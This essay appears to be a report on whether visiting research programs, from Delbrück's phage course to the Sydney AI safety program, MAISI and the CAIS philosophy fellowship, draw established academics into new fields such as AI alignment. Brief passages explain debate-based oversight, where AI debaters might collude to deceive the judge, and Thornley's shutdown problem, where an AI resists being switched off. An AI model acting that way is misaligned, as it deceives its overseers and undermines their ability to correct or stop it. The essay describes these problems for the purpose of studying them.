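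Most of the theory would almost certainly have appeared without the program. Donoho reached similar results at about the same time as Candès and his co-authors, and both had drafts by the program's second week. The program probably sped up the follow-up work and spread the method to other fields. Even this is hard to credit to one semester, because *Measure What Should be Measured* describes the fields involved as already used to close collaboration when compressed sensing arrived. IPAM may have contributed to that collaboration too, since its *Multiscale Geometric Analysis* (2003) announced a workshop with nearly the same aims for January 2003.

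Mathematicians have since used the story to defend their funding. Donoho (2017) told it at a briefing organized by staff of MSRI and the American Mathematical Society. After the government cut off IPAM's money, Tao wrote in *I'm an award-winning mathematician. Trump just cut my funding* (August 2025) that his research at IPAM "helped lead to" algorithms that make MRI scans up to ten times faster. Norman Matloff, a retired computer scientist, called this "a stretch" in Compact's *How to Reform Science Funding*, partly because the patents went to Donoho and Stanford.

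Matloff also quotes Tao's reply to a similar criticism. Tao accepted that medical imaging researchers had found very similar algorithms by experiment, in some cases decades earlier, but argued that the theorems added clarity and trust and helped persuade manufacturers such as Siemens to use the method. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, and "helped lead to" is a modest claim. But the reply defends the mathematics more than the program, because the first theorem came before the program.

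### The phage course

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. One phage can enter a bacterium and produce about 200 more in half an hour, which made phages convenient for studying how living things copy themselves. Max Delbrück, a German physicist, left Berlin for Caltech in 1937 on a Rockefeller Fellowship. He began there with fruit fly genetics but quickly switched to working on phages with Emory Ellis, according to the Caltech Oral Histories.

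In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. It lasted a few weeks and ran every year for 26 years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on basic calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Few physicists would have found the test difficult, and they could use the same skills to interpret experiments in the course.

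Leo Szilard, the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction could work, was one of the most eminent physicists to take the phage course. After the war he turned against nuclear weapons and the big-team physics that had produced them. He became professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago in October 1946 and learned how to do experiments in his new field only afterwards, when he took the course in 1947.

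In *Collected Works of Leo Szilard*, Szilard describes the problem he faced in 1946 as "converting myself into a biologist". He teamed up with Aaron Novick, a physical chemist he knew from the wartime uranium project, and both trained in summer courses, including Delbrück's phage course and Cornelis van Niel's course in Pacific Grove, California, on the biochemistry of bacteria. Without Delbrück's course, Szilard would probably still have become a biologist, though perhaps more slowly or with different experiments.

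The course seems to have helped him. He and Novick kept laboratory notebooks from 1948 to 1953, according to the Online Archive of California. Papers at the UC San Diego Library show that in December 1950 they described the chemostat, a device that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate, and that in 1951 they published experiments on mutations in bacteria grown in it. A physicist's habits were useful here because the device had to control growth precisely enough to measure it.

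Szilard also brought other people into the field. Between November 1949 and June 1950 he arranged meetings in the Midwest for researchers who studied bacteria and viruses, among them Salvador Luria and James Watson, according to SNAC's *Szilard, Leo*. Lark (2015), a biologist, recalled that Szilard thought Lark's education lacked focus and told him to spend the summer in either the phage course or van Niel's. Lark applied to Cold Spring Harbor and got a place, though there was no job there to help him pay for the course. He too used the course to train for a field that someone else had persuaded him to enter.

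Others came to phages by different routes. Watson, who had trained in biology, said the main attraction was the portrait of Delbrück in a book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. The French microbiologist André Lwoff met Delbrück's group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and "swallowed everything with enthusiasm", but he was busy with other questions and did not start work on lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium, until about 1949. Anyone surveying him as he left in 1946 would have expected him to start at once, but would have concluded two years later that the visit had no effect.

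Of the three cases, only the phage course has a known number of participants. Of about 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences. This is 23 percent, an impressive share for a few weeks' teaching. But the students ranged from recent doctorates to eminent physicists, and there is no separate figure for senior people. They had also chosen to apply, and the memoir concludes only that the course must "at least have" confirmed an existing interest. If 15 percent of the 130 students would have entered the field anyway, the course added about ten researchers in ten years rather than 30.

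### Conditions the cases share

In all three cases, people brought methods that worked in the new subject. Kardar knew statistical physics, Tao knew Fourier analysis and random matrices, and Szilard was used to precise measurement. Their methods probably spared them some of the disadvantage that scientists face when they move far from their earlier work.

Tao and Szilard also had a first problem they could solve. Candès brought Tao a precise question that he had already partly solved. Beginners on the phage course could use one of seven standard phages that all infected the same strain of bacteria, because Delbrück had persuaded his colleagues in 1944 to agree on them. Before that, most researchers had used strains they isolated themselves and could not easily compare results. An organizer who wants newcomers in a neglected field could similarly agree in advance on a few standard problems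 and on what would count as a solution. KITP names no first problem for Kardar, so his case adds nothing on this point.

The people who stayed with a subject also stayed in touch with one another. Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947, drew eight people. From 1950 to 1981 the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor, with hundreds of participants. Candès and Tao lived close enough to keep working together after the program. IPAM (2026) now typically invites the participants in each long program back for reunion conferences one and a half and two and a half years after it ends. The second reunion would also be a good time to ask who still works on the subject, although people who had left it would be less likely to come.

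Szilard had already decided to leave physics and had a job that paid him to do biology, and his case suggests that a program's influence on a career depends on such conditions. Most senior visitors have not decided to leave their field, and they go home to jobs in it.

All these conditions come from successful programs, and programs that changed nobody's direction may have met them too. A funder should treat them as sensible precautions until someone checks whether they are less common in programs that failed.

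### Why successes cannot give a rate

Suppose that 1 percent of KITP's 772 participants in 2024–25 were about to change subject anyway, and that the programs had no effect on anyone. The institute could still collect seven or eight true stories a year of scientists who changed subject after a visit, or more than 70 in a decade. Many of those scientists would sincerely credit the visit, because they enjoyed it and it came just before the change.

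Success stories would therefore turn up whether or not programs work, so finding one, however dramatic, should hardly affect estimates of how often a visit changes a career. Famous cases are especially misleading, since people retell them because the result was important. Compressed sensing, for example, could be credited to a preschool as easily as to a program.

Individual cases can still disprove a particular claim or suggest how a change happens. The date on the June paper, for example, shows that IPAM's program did not bring Candès and Tao together. To estimate how often such changes happen, an evaluator has to choose the programs first and then find out what everyone who attended did afterward.

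### Looking for a program that moved nobody

A program after which no visitor took up new problems would be at least as informative as another success, but neither institutes nor historians have much reason to write about one. The closest thing to a published null result is the NIMBioS study, in which working group members did not publish in noticeably more subject categories.

IPAM's 2004 program may be a partial example. The organizers hoped it would also help materials scientists describe the fine structure of materials such as metals, and they planned to invite genomics specialists. They mentioned hydrodynamics and text analysis as further possibilities. Three years later, an IPAM article credited the program with advances in spectroscopy, MRI, error-correcting codes and seismic imaging, but mentioned none of these subjects. The article was about one successful idea, so some of the other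 hopes may have worked out too. An evaluator could find out by tracking the later work of the materials scientists and genomics researchers who attended.

One program in which no newcomer stayed with the subject would not prove much, though. Suppose, as before, that a program has 13 newcomers and each has a 15 percent chance of staying. The chance that none stays is 0.85¹³, or about 12 percent, so roughly one such program in eight would look like a complete failure. If the program had no effect and 5 percent would have taken up the subject anyway, the chance would be 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent. With a reliable estimate of that baseline, a dozen programs of this size would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. KITP runs about that many in a year, but the evaluator would have to choose which year to study before looking at what any of the visitors did next.

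## AI alignment programs at mathematics and computer science institutes

Institutes have barely begun to hold programs on AI alignment, so there are not yet a dozen to compare. In late 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week program on AI safety, which includes alignment. It seems to be the only full program on the subject that an established mathematics institute has held. Elsewhere there have been workshops of a week or less and a few single talks. A new organization in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), plans to host mathematics faculty for a whole semester from January 2027.

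### Six weeks in Sydney

The Sydney period ran from November 3 to December 12, 2025, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*. Its organizers were Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne; Susan Wei, who works on the statistics of neural networks; and Geordie Williamson, whose field is representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices. They think many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". They mainly wanted to set out guiding questions with help from experts in AI development, and also to bring together some of the most interesting thinkers in the field.

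The institute lists 31 sessions over 30 working days, a lighter timetable than that of KITP's particle theory program. Two sessions took place in the first week and twelve in the last. The list is probably incomplete, since it includes a third lecture by Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo but no second.

Many of the sessions were about idealized agents. Wyeth lectured on Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting from every computer program that could have produced the data, with more weight on shorter programs. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, gave two lectures on AIXI, his mathematical definition of an agent that uses this kind of prediction to choose the best actions. Vanessa Kosoy gave seven talks, more than anyone else. Several were about how an agent should learn when the world is more complicated than any model it can hold. Another was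 about Newcomb's paradox, in which an agent has to treat its own choices as predictable.

The other main subject was singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistics. Many settings of a neural network's weights fit the data almost equally well. The volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its error is *w*². The error is below ε when |*w*| < ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, the condition is |*w*| < ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, *w* can be anywhere within 0.01 of the best value in the first case and within 0.1 in the second. Bayesian learning tends to favor solutions with a smaller λ, because more of the nearby settings fit almost as well.

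Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold and have their own methods for calculating it, so those who come to this subject start with a useful tool, as Tao and Szilard did in theirs. The connection with safety is less certain. Will Troiani presented it as a hypothesis that this geometry records how a model computes its answers. Simon Pepin Lehalleur wrote in his abstract that the theory does not by itself explain how computational structure appears in the geometry. If the hypothesis is wrong, a geometer could do good work on λ for years without helping to align an AI system.

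In the remaining sessions, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, spoke about working out what happens inside neural networks. Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, answered questions about the field of safety research, and Beba Cibralic, a researcher at RAND, answered questions about policy.

Some of the introductory material came late for a program meant to provide an entry point. The session "Making sense of alignment agendas" took place on December 8 and the introductory talk on algebraic geometry and learning theory on December 9, both in the final week. A newcomer who could stay only for the first two weeks would have missed both, but not Murfet's introduction or Lau's question session. Starting with several days of tutorials, as the Simons Institute usually does, would have suited such a visitor better.

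### Speakers and participants

The institute named 17 speakers. Their abstracts and affiliations are enough to classify them roughly, but a reliable classification would require checking what each had published before November 2025.

| Speakers | Subject in Sydney | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy, Marcus Hutter, Cole Wyeth | Theory of agents and learning | Insiders |
| Daniel Murfet, Edmund Lau, Chris Elliott, Will Troiani, Simon Pepin Lehalleur | Singular learning theory | Insiders |
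| Susan Wei | Statistics of neural networks | Insider |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability | Insider |
| Beba Cibralic | Policy and governance | Insider to AI safety, though not to its mathematics |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Cryptography and trust in AI | Had already lectured on AI safety |
| Peter Bartlett | Gradient descent | Insider to the theory of deep learning, perhaps a newcomer to safety |
| Vinayak Pathak, Andy Gordon, Ronan Hitchcock, Liam Carroll | Various | Unclear |

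Murfet's status is the easiest to establish, because *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, from the safety research training program MATS, describes projects he helps supervise there that apply singular learning theory to AI safety. Goldwasser and Bartlett are the most eminent of the possible newcomers, but each gave only one lecture, both on December 10. Bartlett's explained why gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, often works better with steps large enough to make the error oscillate. That topic is marginal to a program on alignment, though it would be central to one on the mathematics of neural networks.

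Insiders naturally give most of the talks at a program meant to teach newcomers. The newcomers would have been in the audience, but the institute apparently hasn't published the participant list an evaluator would need. Williamson would also be worth following, because he helped organize the program but comes from a distant field. Even with the participant list, nobody could check for lasting change before December 2028.

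### A week in Berkeley

The Simons Institute instead held a week-long workshop on safety within a longer program on language models. It ran the workshop with the Montreal research consortium IVADO from April 14 to 18, 2025. According to IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, the organizers intended the workshop to be "futuristic" and to focus on how a superintelligent system could remain safe. The organizers were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy and Sasha Rush, and the Berkeley theoretical computer scientist Umesh Vazirani.

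The agenda had a panel discussion and 23 talks over five days, most of them an hour long. Several speakers already worked on safety full time, including Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Others came from theory. Goldwasser asked what cryptography can contribute to AI safety, eight months before her lecture in Sydney, and Georgios Piliouras of the Singapore University of Technology and Design spoke about debate games. IVADO paid for 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend, according to its *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025). Protesters calling for an end to all AI development interrupted one of the talks.

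This was the third major workshop of the semester on language models. A theorist who had come to Berkeley to study why such models work could hear about alignment for a week without arranging another trip. An institute can reach newcomers cheaply this way because the audience is already in the building. But a week with so many talks leaves little time to try a problem, though semester visitors could continue with one afterwards.

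Apparently nobody has checked whether any of the semester's visitors went on to work on alignment. The speakers' later appearances provide little evidence. Goldwasser and Murfet both spoke in Sydney, but Murfet already worked in the field and Goldwasser's Berkeley lecture was also about safety. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, gave a talk on safety in Berkeley, but by then he was also working at OpenAI. A good check would follow the semester's long-term visitors who had published nothing on alignment before 2025 and compare them with long-term visitors to Simons programs on language models or machine learning that had no safety workshop.

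IVADO followed the workshop with its own semester in the fall of 2025, on the risks and scientific challenges of autonomous AI agents. Its subject was closer to safety than the Berkeley semester's, and it would be worth finding out how many people attended both semesters.

### Other institutes in 2026 and 2027

The American mathematics institutes have so far mostly held short workshops. IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability*, held from August 31 to September 4, 2026, brought together researchers in mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics and other fields. Topics included whether there are limits to how well people can understand neural networks. The four organizers included Terence Tao and Alexander Oldenziel, who works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that funds AI safety research. A funder's staff can therefore help organize an event instead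 of only waiting for proposals, at least if a mathematician of Tao's standing is willing to organize it with them.

Other workshops concern topics close to alignment. EnCORE, a data science institute, held a three-day workshop on interpretability in San Diego in February 2026 and noted the topic's growing importance for theoretical computer scientists. The American Institute of Mathematics' *Mathematical foundations for AI agents in complex environments* (September 28 to October 2, 2026) was about systems that fail because they were trained on fixed benchmarks rather than in changing environments. IPAM's *Emerging Algorithms and Mathematical Paradigms for Reliable Next-Generation AI* describes a week-long workshop on sampling methods in AI, to be held in February 2027, which hopes to provide rigorous guarantees, including for safety.

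The Isaac Newton Institute has done less. Its *Math for AI Safety* was a single talk in a workshop on random geometry. The speaker used a problem from probability to show where language models reason well and where they fail, then suggested research directions. The institute's spring 2026 workshop, *INI AI for Maths and Open Science*, was about AI as a tool for mathematicians. A copy of its schedule, *Future Programmes*, includes optimal transport and marine technology in 2027 but apparently nothing on AI safety. KITP has hosted programs on deep learning and on generative models in physics, but neither seems to have been about alignment.

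Some participants in programs on related subjects work on AI safety. Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist who co-founded the safety research organization Simplex, was a senior fellow in IPAM's 2024 program on the mathematics of intelligence, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*. It is unclear whether he was already working on safety when he arrived.

From spring 2027, SLMath will run month-long programs open to visits of one to four weeks (SLMath, *Spring 2027 Call for Membership*), a new format that might suit alignment. The first programs cover commutative algebra, machine learning for mathematics, formal libraries of definitions, and singularities in differential equations. SLMath's building will also host a winter school in early 2027 on predicting the behavior of neural networks (SLMath, *Upcoming Scientific Events*). MAISI and ARC are organizing and supporting the school,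 so SLMath doesn't need to run its own program on the subject.

Mathematicians are paying attention to AI, but mainly to how it will affect mathematics. In October 2026, 32 of them met at Harvard for two days and split into five working groups, on research evaluation, coordinated action, open-source tools, formal proof and collaboration with AI companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions safety in a recommendation on partnerships between universities, industry and government. An alignment program has to compete with this work for the same people's time.

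### A semester for mathematics faculty

MAISI's plan comes closest to a program designed for senior newcomers. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Coefficient Giving has provided the first $10 million. The institute will hold learning seminars, research seminars and working groups, and intends to teach visitors existing theories quickly (Be Giant, *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*).

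MAISI's scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. He founded it with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, according to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. Tsimerman is a senior scientist who changed subject, but no visiting program seems to have been responsible. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he had already co-written a paper in 2025 on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. After winning the medal, he announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. Hemmadi reports that he took leave from Toronto to do so, but Jackson writes that he founded MAISI instead.

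The budget is generous by the standards of visiting programs. Hosting 30 people for a 15-week semester takes 3,150 visitor-days, which would cost $630,000 to $1 million at KITP's rates. Paying each visitor a salary for those weeks, at a rate of $180,000 a year, would add about $1.6 million. On these assumptions, $10 million would pay for about four semesters.

A semester is about three times as long as a 36-day visit and so costs about three times as much per person. In the earlier example, 15 percent of newcomers stayed with the subject and 5 percent would have taken it up anyway. To match the shorter visit's cost per additional researcher, a semester would need about a third of its visitors to stay with the subject, which is possible but untested.

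The share who would have moved anyway may also be higher than 5 percent. In the 2026 forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician described colleagues as anxious about AI and said that senior researchers were leaving for AI companies. This account is anecdotal. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in July 2026, found many of them optimistic about their own work. Still, many people who apply to MAISI now are probably already looking to leave their old subject. MAISI could estimate the share who would have moved anyway by following the applicants it narrowly turned down.

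MAISI intends to skip peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes and blogs. Tsimerman told Be Giant that "we really aren't interested in credit at all". That is reasonable for a Fields medalist, but a visitor who needs a grant renewed will have to show papers to a committee at home. The Harvard summit recommended that universities reward more kinds of scholarly work, which would help MAISI's visitors. Anyone evaluating the semester would also have to count more than journal articles, or it could look like a failure even if its visitors did a lot of work on alignment.

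### Debate as an interactive proof

Theorists are most useful on alignment questions that can be stated precisely and have a simple case to start from. One such question is how people could check the work of an AI system much more capable than they are, a problem known as scalable oversight. Irving and Piliouras spoke in Berkeley about approaches to it.

Theoretical computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, when Goldwasser and others invented interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier cannot repeat the prover's calculation, but well-chosen questions will almost certainly expose a false claim. Debate adds a second powerful system that tries to show the first one is wrong, and a person or a simple program acts as judge.

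A long sum shows how this works. Suppose system A claims that a list of 1,048,576 numbers, which is 2²⁰, adds up to S. The judge can look up any single number and add two numbers together, but has no time to add up the list. The debate goes as follows:

1. A states a total for the first half of the list and a total for the second half. The judge checks that the two add up to S.
2. System B picks the half whose total it disputes.
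3. A splits that half in two and states a total for each part. The judge checks the addition, and B picks again.
4. After 20 rounds, one number is left. The judge looks it up and compares it with A's claim.

If S is wrong, at least one of A's two totals must be wrong, because two correct totals would add up to the correct answer. B can always pick a part with a wrong total, so after 20 rounds A is left claiming a wrong value for a single number. If S is correct, A can give the correct totals every time, and B has no error to find. The judge does 20 additions and looks up one number instead of doing more than a million additions, and the side that is right wins as long as it plays well.

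A classical theorem on two-player games shows how much a judge can gain from watching two perfect players. A judge working alone in polynomial time can solve the problems in the class P. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If the same judge watches two perfect players for a polynomial number of moves, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

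The argument depends on assumptions that may fail for real AI systems. B found the false half by adding it up, so B had to be able to do the whole calculation. In a million-step argument about whether a drug is safe, B might know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, so A could win with a false claim. Which kinds of argument allow an honest player to win with a realistic amount of computing is a question in complexity theory, which theorists can study without a laboratory.

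Two further assumptions are less mathematical, and either may fail. The first is that the human judge gets the last step right, which is harder when the step depends on the meaning of a word rather than on a number. The second is that training produces systems that play well and do not cooperate to deceive the judge. A theorem about perfect players therefore helps with only part of the problem, and the complexity theorist who proves it will need colleagues who run experiments to test whether her assumptions are realistic.

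### Predicting rare failures

Probabilists might prefer mechanistic estimation, ARC's name for the subject of the winter school at SLMath. A developer wants to know how often a model will do something dangerous. Developers usually run the model on many inputs and count the dangerous cases, but this fails when the behavior is extremely rare.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the simple example of a network whose output depends on three independent conditions all being true. If each holds for about one input in a million, all three hold for about one in 10¹⁸, and a developer would need roughly that many samples to see it happen. A developer who knows this structure can instead estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, which takes about three million samples in all.

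Multiplying the probabilities of three conditions to estimate how often all of them hold assumes that they are independent, which is hard to know. If each condition had a probability of one in a million and all three held on exactly the same inputs, the real probability would also be one in a million, and the product would be too low by a factor of a trillion. For a real network, researchers have to find out from the weights which parts depend on each other and how strongly. Probabilists have long studied sums and products of dependent quantities, so this gives them a first problem close to their own methods.

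Researchers have made some progress on simple networks. *Mechanistic Understanding of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Winer, 2026), a talk dated during the IPAM workshop, showed how to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running any inputs through it. The method follows the approximate distribution of values from layer to layer. For wide enough networks, it reaches a given accuracy with much less computation than sampling.

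However, a network has random weights only before training. Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, a talk from the first day of the same week, compared untrained networks to physical systems and trained ones to biological systems, full of accidents and idiosyncrasies. Batson, who works at Anthropic, added that the field lacks a strong theory of how training produces the structures his team finds, and he offered concrete open problems. Physicists and probabilists who want to start with untrained networks will find suitable problems, but it would help to ask early whether their results are likely to hold after training.

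### Ready-made problems

The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives mathematicians a collection of open problems to start from, which is close to what the Sydney organizers wanted to produce. A companion project collects computer-checked proofs related to safety and records verdicts on submitted solutions. Newcomers now have standard problems and a way to tell whether they have solved one, much as beginners on the phage course had standard phages. Judging by the Harvard experiment, though, the collection would probably be more useful if it were presented on the first day of a program than if it were posted on a website.

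An earlier attempt to interest mathematicians in alignment is less encouraging. A participant in the *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thread recalled that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, presented alignment as a mathematical problem and tried to break it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. The institute later mostly gave up on completing that agenda in time. Someone else asked whether such problems had ever drawn in a person who would otherwise have lost interest, but apparently nobody has tried to count how many people this describes.

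Some people in the thread thought that alignment problems tend to be either too vague to work on or too hard to solve, and a working mathematician agreed. Another participant argued that pointing people at the parts that matter does not work. If they are right, problems that suit visiting mathematicians better may have less to do with alignment. Debate and mechanistic estimation are partial counterexamples, since both start from a practical need and lead to exact questions. Still, organizers should ask someone who works on real AI systems what solving each problem would change, and leave out problems for which there is no good answer.

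### Fourteen months' notice

Most institutes' slow schedules are a particular problem for a subject that changes as fast as AI. Kannan set a deadline of June 15, 2026 for Simons programs in the fall of 2027 or later, so organizers had to choose their theme at least 14 months ahead. The Safety-Guaranteed LLMs workshop took place 14 months before that deadline. In 2025, according to Understanding AI, leading models came close to the best high school students in mathematics competitions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in discrete geometry, and in July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions.

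Newer organizations move faster. MAISI announced its plans in September 2026 and will start its first full semester four months later. Iliad closed applications for a three-month fellowship six weeks before it began (*Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*). The UK AI Security Institute gave theorists new to safety less than three months' notice of a conference in London (Irving, 2025). The public notice for a program in Sydney, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (Meister, 2025), appeared ten weeks before the program opened, though the organizers must have started planning earlier. Such short notice may be difficult for senior professors with teaching duties, so a fast program could end up with younger visitors or people who were already free to leave.

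The short intensive format that the Simons Institute introduced in 2026 may reduce the time visitors spend away from home, but proposals for it had the same deadline as other proposals. It will help programs keep up with AI only if the institute also approves them faster. KITP's rapid response workshops, which can start within six months, are a better model for responding to a sudden discovery. For a longer program, organizers can choose a theme that will not date quickly. When a weak judge can trust a stronger system will probably still be an open question in late 2027, whereas a program about the weaknesses of one current model could be out of date before it starts.

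Rapid progress in AI also affects which problems are worth giving to newcomers. A precise, self-contained problem with a solution that a computer can check is ideal for a ten-week visitor, but AI systems are getting better at solving such problems. Tsimerman told Understanding AI he was confident that AI will "very shortly" become much better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. Many of his colleagues disagreed and expected AI to continue to complement human talent. If Tsimerman is right, mathematicians who visit in late 2027 may contribute more by deciding what a theorem about safety should state than by proving it.

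That kind of judgment takes longer to learn than a proof technique, because a visitor has to understand both the mathematics and how AI systems fail. AI tools might speed this up by explaining a field's standard assumptions to newcomers who are embarrassed to ask. They might also make a first paper so easy to produce that it is only weak evidence that its author will continue. If someone visits a Simons program in the fall of 2027, an evaluator could not establish a durable change until late 2030.

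## Programs that safety organizations and governments run for established academics

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, hosted a group of philosophers from January to August 2023. Three years have passed, just long enough to ask whether the change in their research has lasted. Other safety organizations and the British government have tried a three-week colloquium, an invitation-only conference, research grants and a workshop for people who already shared an approach. OpenAI brought in one professor on leave. None of these organizers had to convince a board of physicists or mathematicians that a neglected problem deserved a program, but they have had more trouble getting senior people to come for long visits.

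### Eight months for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered doctoral students and postdocs $60,000, their student fees and a housing stipend to work on conceptual problems in AI safety (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). It also accepted some professors, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of the fellows' drafts.

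The fellowship was full time, and the organizers explained in the discussion under *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* that fellows would have to pursue unrelated research in their free time. This rule keeps old projects from taking time away from the new subject, but a professor with three doctoral students could hardly agree to it. Even a doctoral student who was interested was unsure about taking seven months off. The pay also suited younger people better. A professor on $180,000 a year earns $120,000 in eight months, twice what the fellowship paid.

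At least twelve philosophers took part. They included three doctoral students, two people who had just finished their doctorates, two postdocs, three assistant professors, a senior research fellow and one associate professor, Simon Goldstein of the Australian Catholic University. If "senior" means holding a permanent post, Goldstein may have been the only senior participant.

Senior philosophers mostly took part in the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship as guest speakers. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 speakers, four of them AI researchers and nine from philosophy or ethics, including Peter Railton, Shelly Kagan and Lara Buchak. At least one of the nine, Vincent Müller, already held a chair in the ethics and philosophy of AI. Apparently nobody has checked whether any of the others took up the subject after their talks.

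Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $1,433,000 grant for the fellowship, a workshop on making AI systems robust to attack, and some competition prizes. The award dates from February 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, 2023). The grant comes to at most about $119,000 for each of the twelve fellows. Their stipends alone would have totaled $720,000.

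### What they wrote

By the center's count, the fellows produced 18 papers, an average of one and a half each. Several fellows applied methods they already had to problems from the safety literature. J. Dmitri Gallow, who works on decision theory, examined instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later cited his work as a reason to doubt some of the traditional arguments for it. William D'Alessandro asked whether an AI system that followed standard duty-based ethics would be safe.

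Elliott Thornley, an Oxford postdoc, worked on the shutdown problem. Suppose an AI system expects to earn its owner ten units of profit if it runs all day and four if someone switches it off at noon. A system that only maximizes profit would give up almost six units of profit to keep people away from the switch. Its designers would like to remove that incentive without making the system useless or giving it a reason to switch itself off. Thornley later proposed training systems to have no preference between being switched off earlier and later. He had already thought about missing preferences in his earlier subject, population ethics, where philosophers ask whether two outcomes with different numbers of people can be impossible to rank.

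The fellows often wrote with one another. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, of Rutgers University–Newark, wrote a journal article, a second paper and opinion pieces together. Four others co-wrote an article arguing that language models cannot replace human participants in research. Working together probably made a first paper easier, but the co-authors were often newcomers too, rather than the productive specialists who seemed to matter most in the co-authorship data. Few of the fellows' joint papers that the center lists include an established alignment researcher, although the center's own staff contributed to a survey on AI deception.

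Some fellows also tried to bring in other people, the hardest outcome on the ladder. Kirk-Giannini and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Nathaniel Sharadin set up a workshop on benchmarking AI systems, scheduled for March 2024 at the University of Hong Kong. The fellows received $50,000 for a workshop to connect technical and conceptual researchers.

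### Who continued

The table compares what each fellow did before and after the program. Papers that fellows wrote during the program do not count as later work.

| Fellow | Position in 2023 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor | Philosophical logic, language | AI safety; laws and institutions for AI |
| J. Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow | Decision theory | AI and rational choice |
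| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor | Already partly AI | Catastrophic risk from AI |
| Nick Laskowski | Assistant professor | Moral philosophy | Moral philosophy, including AI |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor | Unclear | Unclear, apart from the workshop |
| William D'Alessandro | Postdoc | Largely philosophy of mathematics | Effects of AI |
| Elliott Thornley | Postdoc | Population ethics | Decision theory for AI agents |
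| Robert Long | New doctorate | AI consciousness | AI welfare |
| Frank Hong | New doctorate | Unclear | Unknown |
| Jacqueline Harding | Doctoral student | Already interested in AI | Philosophy of AI |
| Harry Lloyd | Doctoral student | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mitchell Barrington | Doctoral student | Unclear | Unknown |

Eight of the twelve clearly went on working on AI. It is unclear whether Sharadin and Lloyd did. The University of Oxford listed their paper with D'Alessandro on language models and biological weapons risk as forthcoming, but D'Alessandro wrote it while at the center, according to *William D’Alessandro* from MINT, a research group on the philosophy of AI. Hong and Barrington may have continued. Hong had been asking how to justify human survival if AI systems could benefit more than people from the same resources, and Barrington had been asking how to train absolute constraints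 into AI systems.

Three of the eight were interested in AI before they arrived. Long had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Manifund, a funding platform. He already worked on AI consciousness, the subject he studied as a fellow, and later founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems can suffer or have other interests that matter morally. Kirk-Giannini had shifted part of his research toward AI in graduate school, according to Rutgers University. Stanford HAI's *Jacqueline Harding* describes her interest in explainable AI during the second year of her doctorate, probably before the fellowship.

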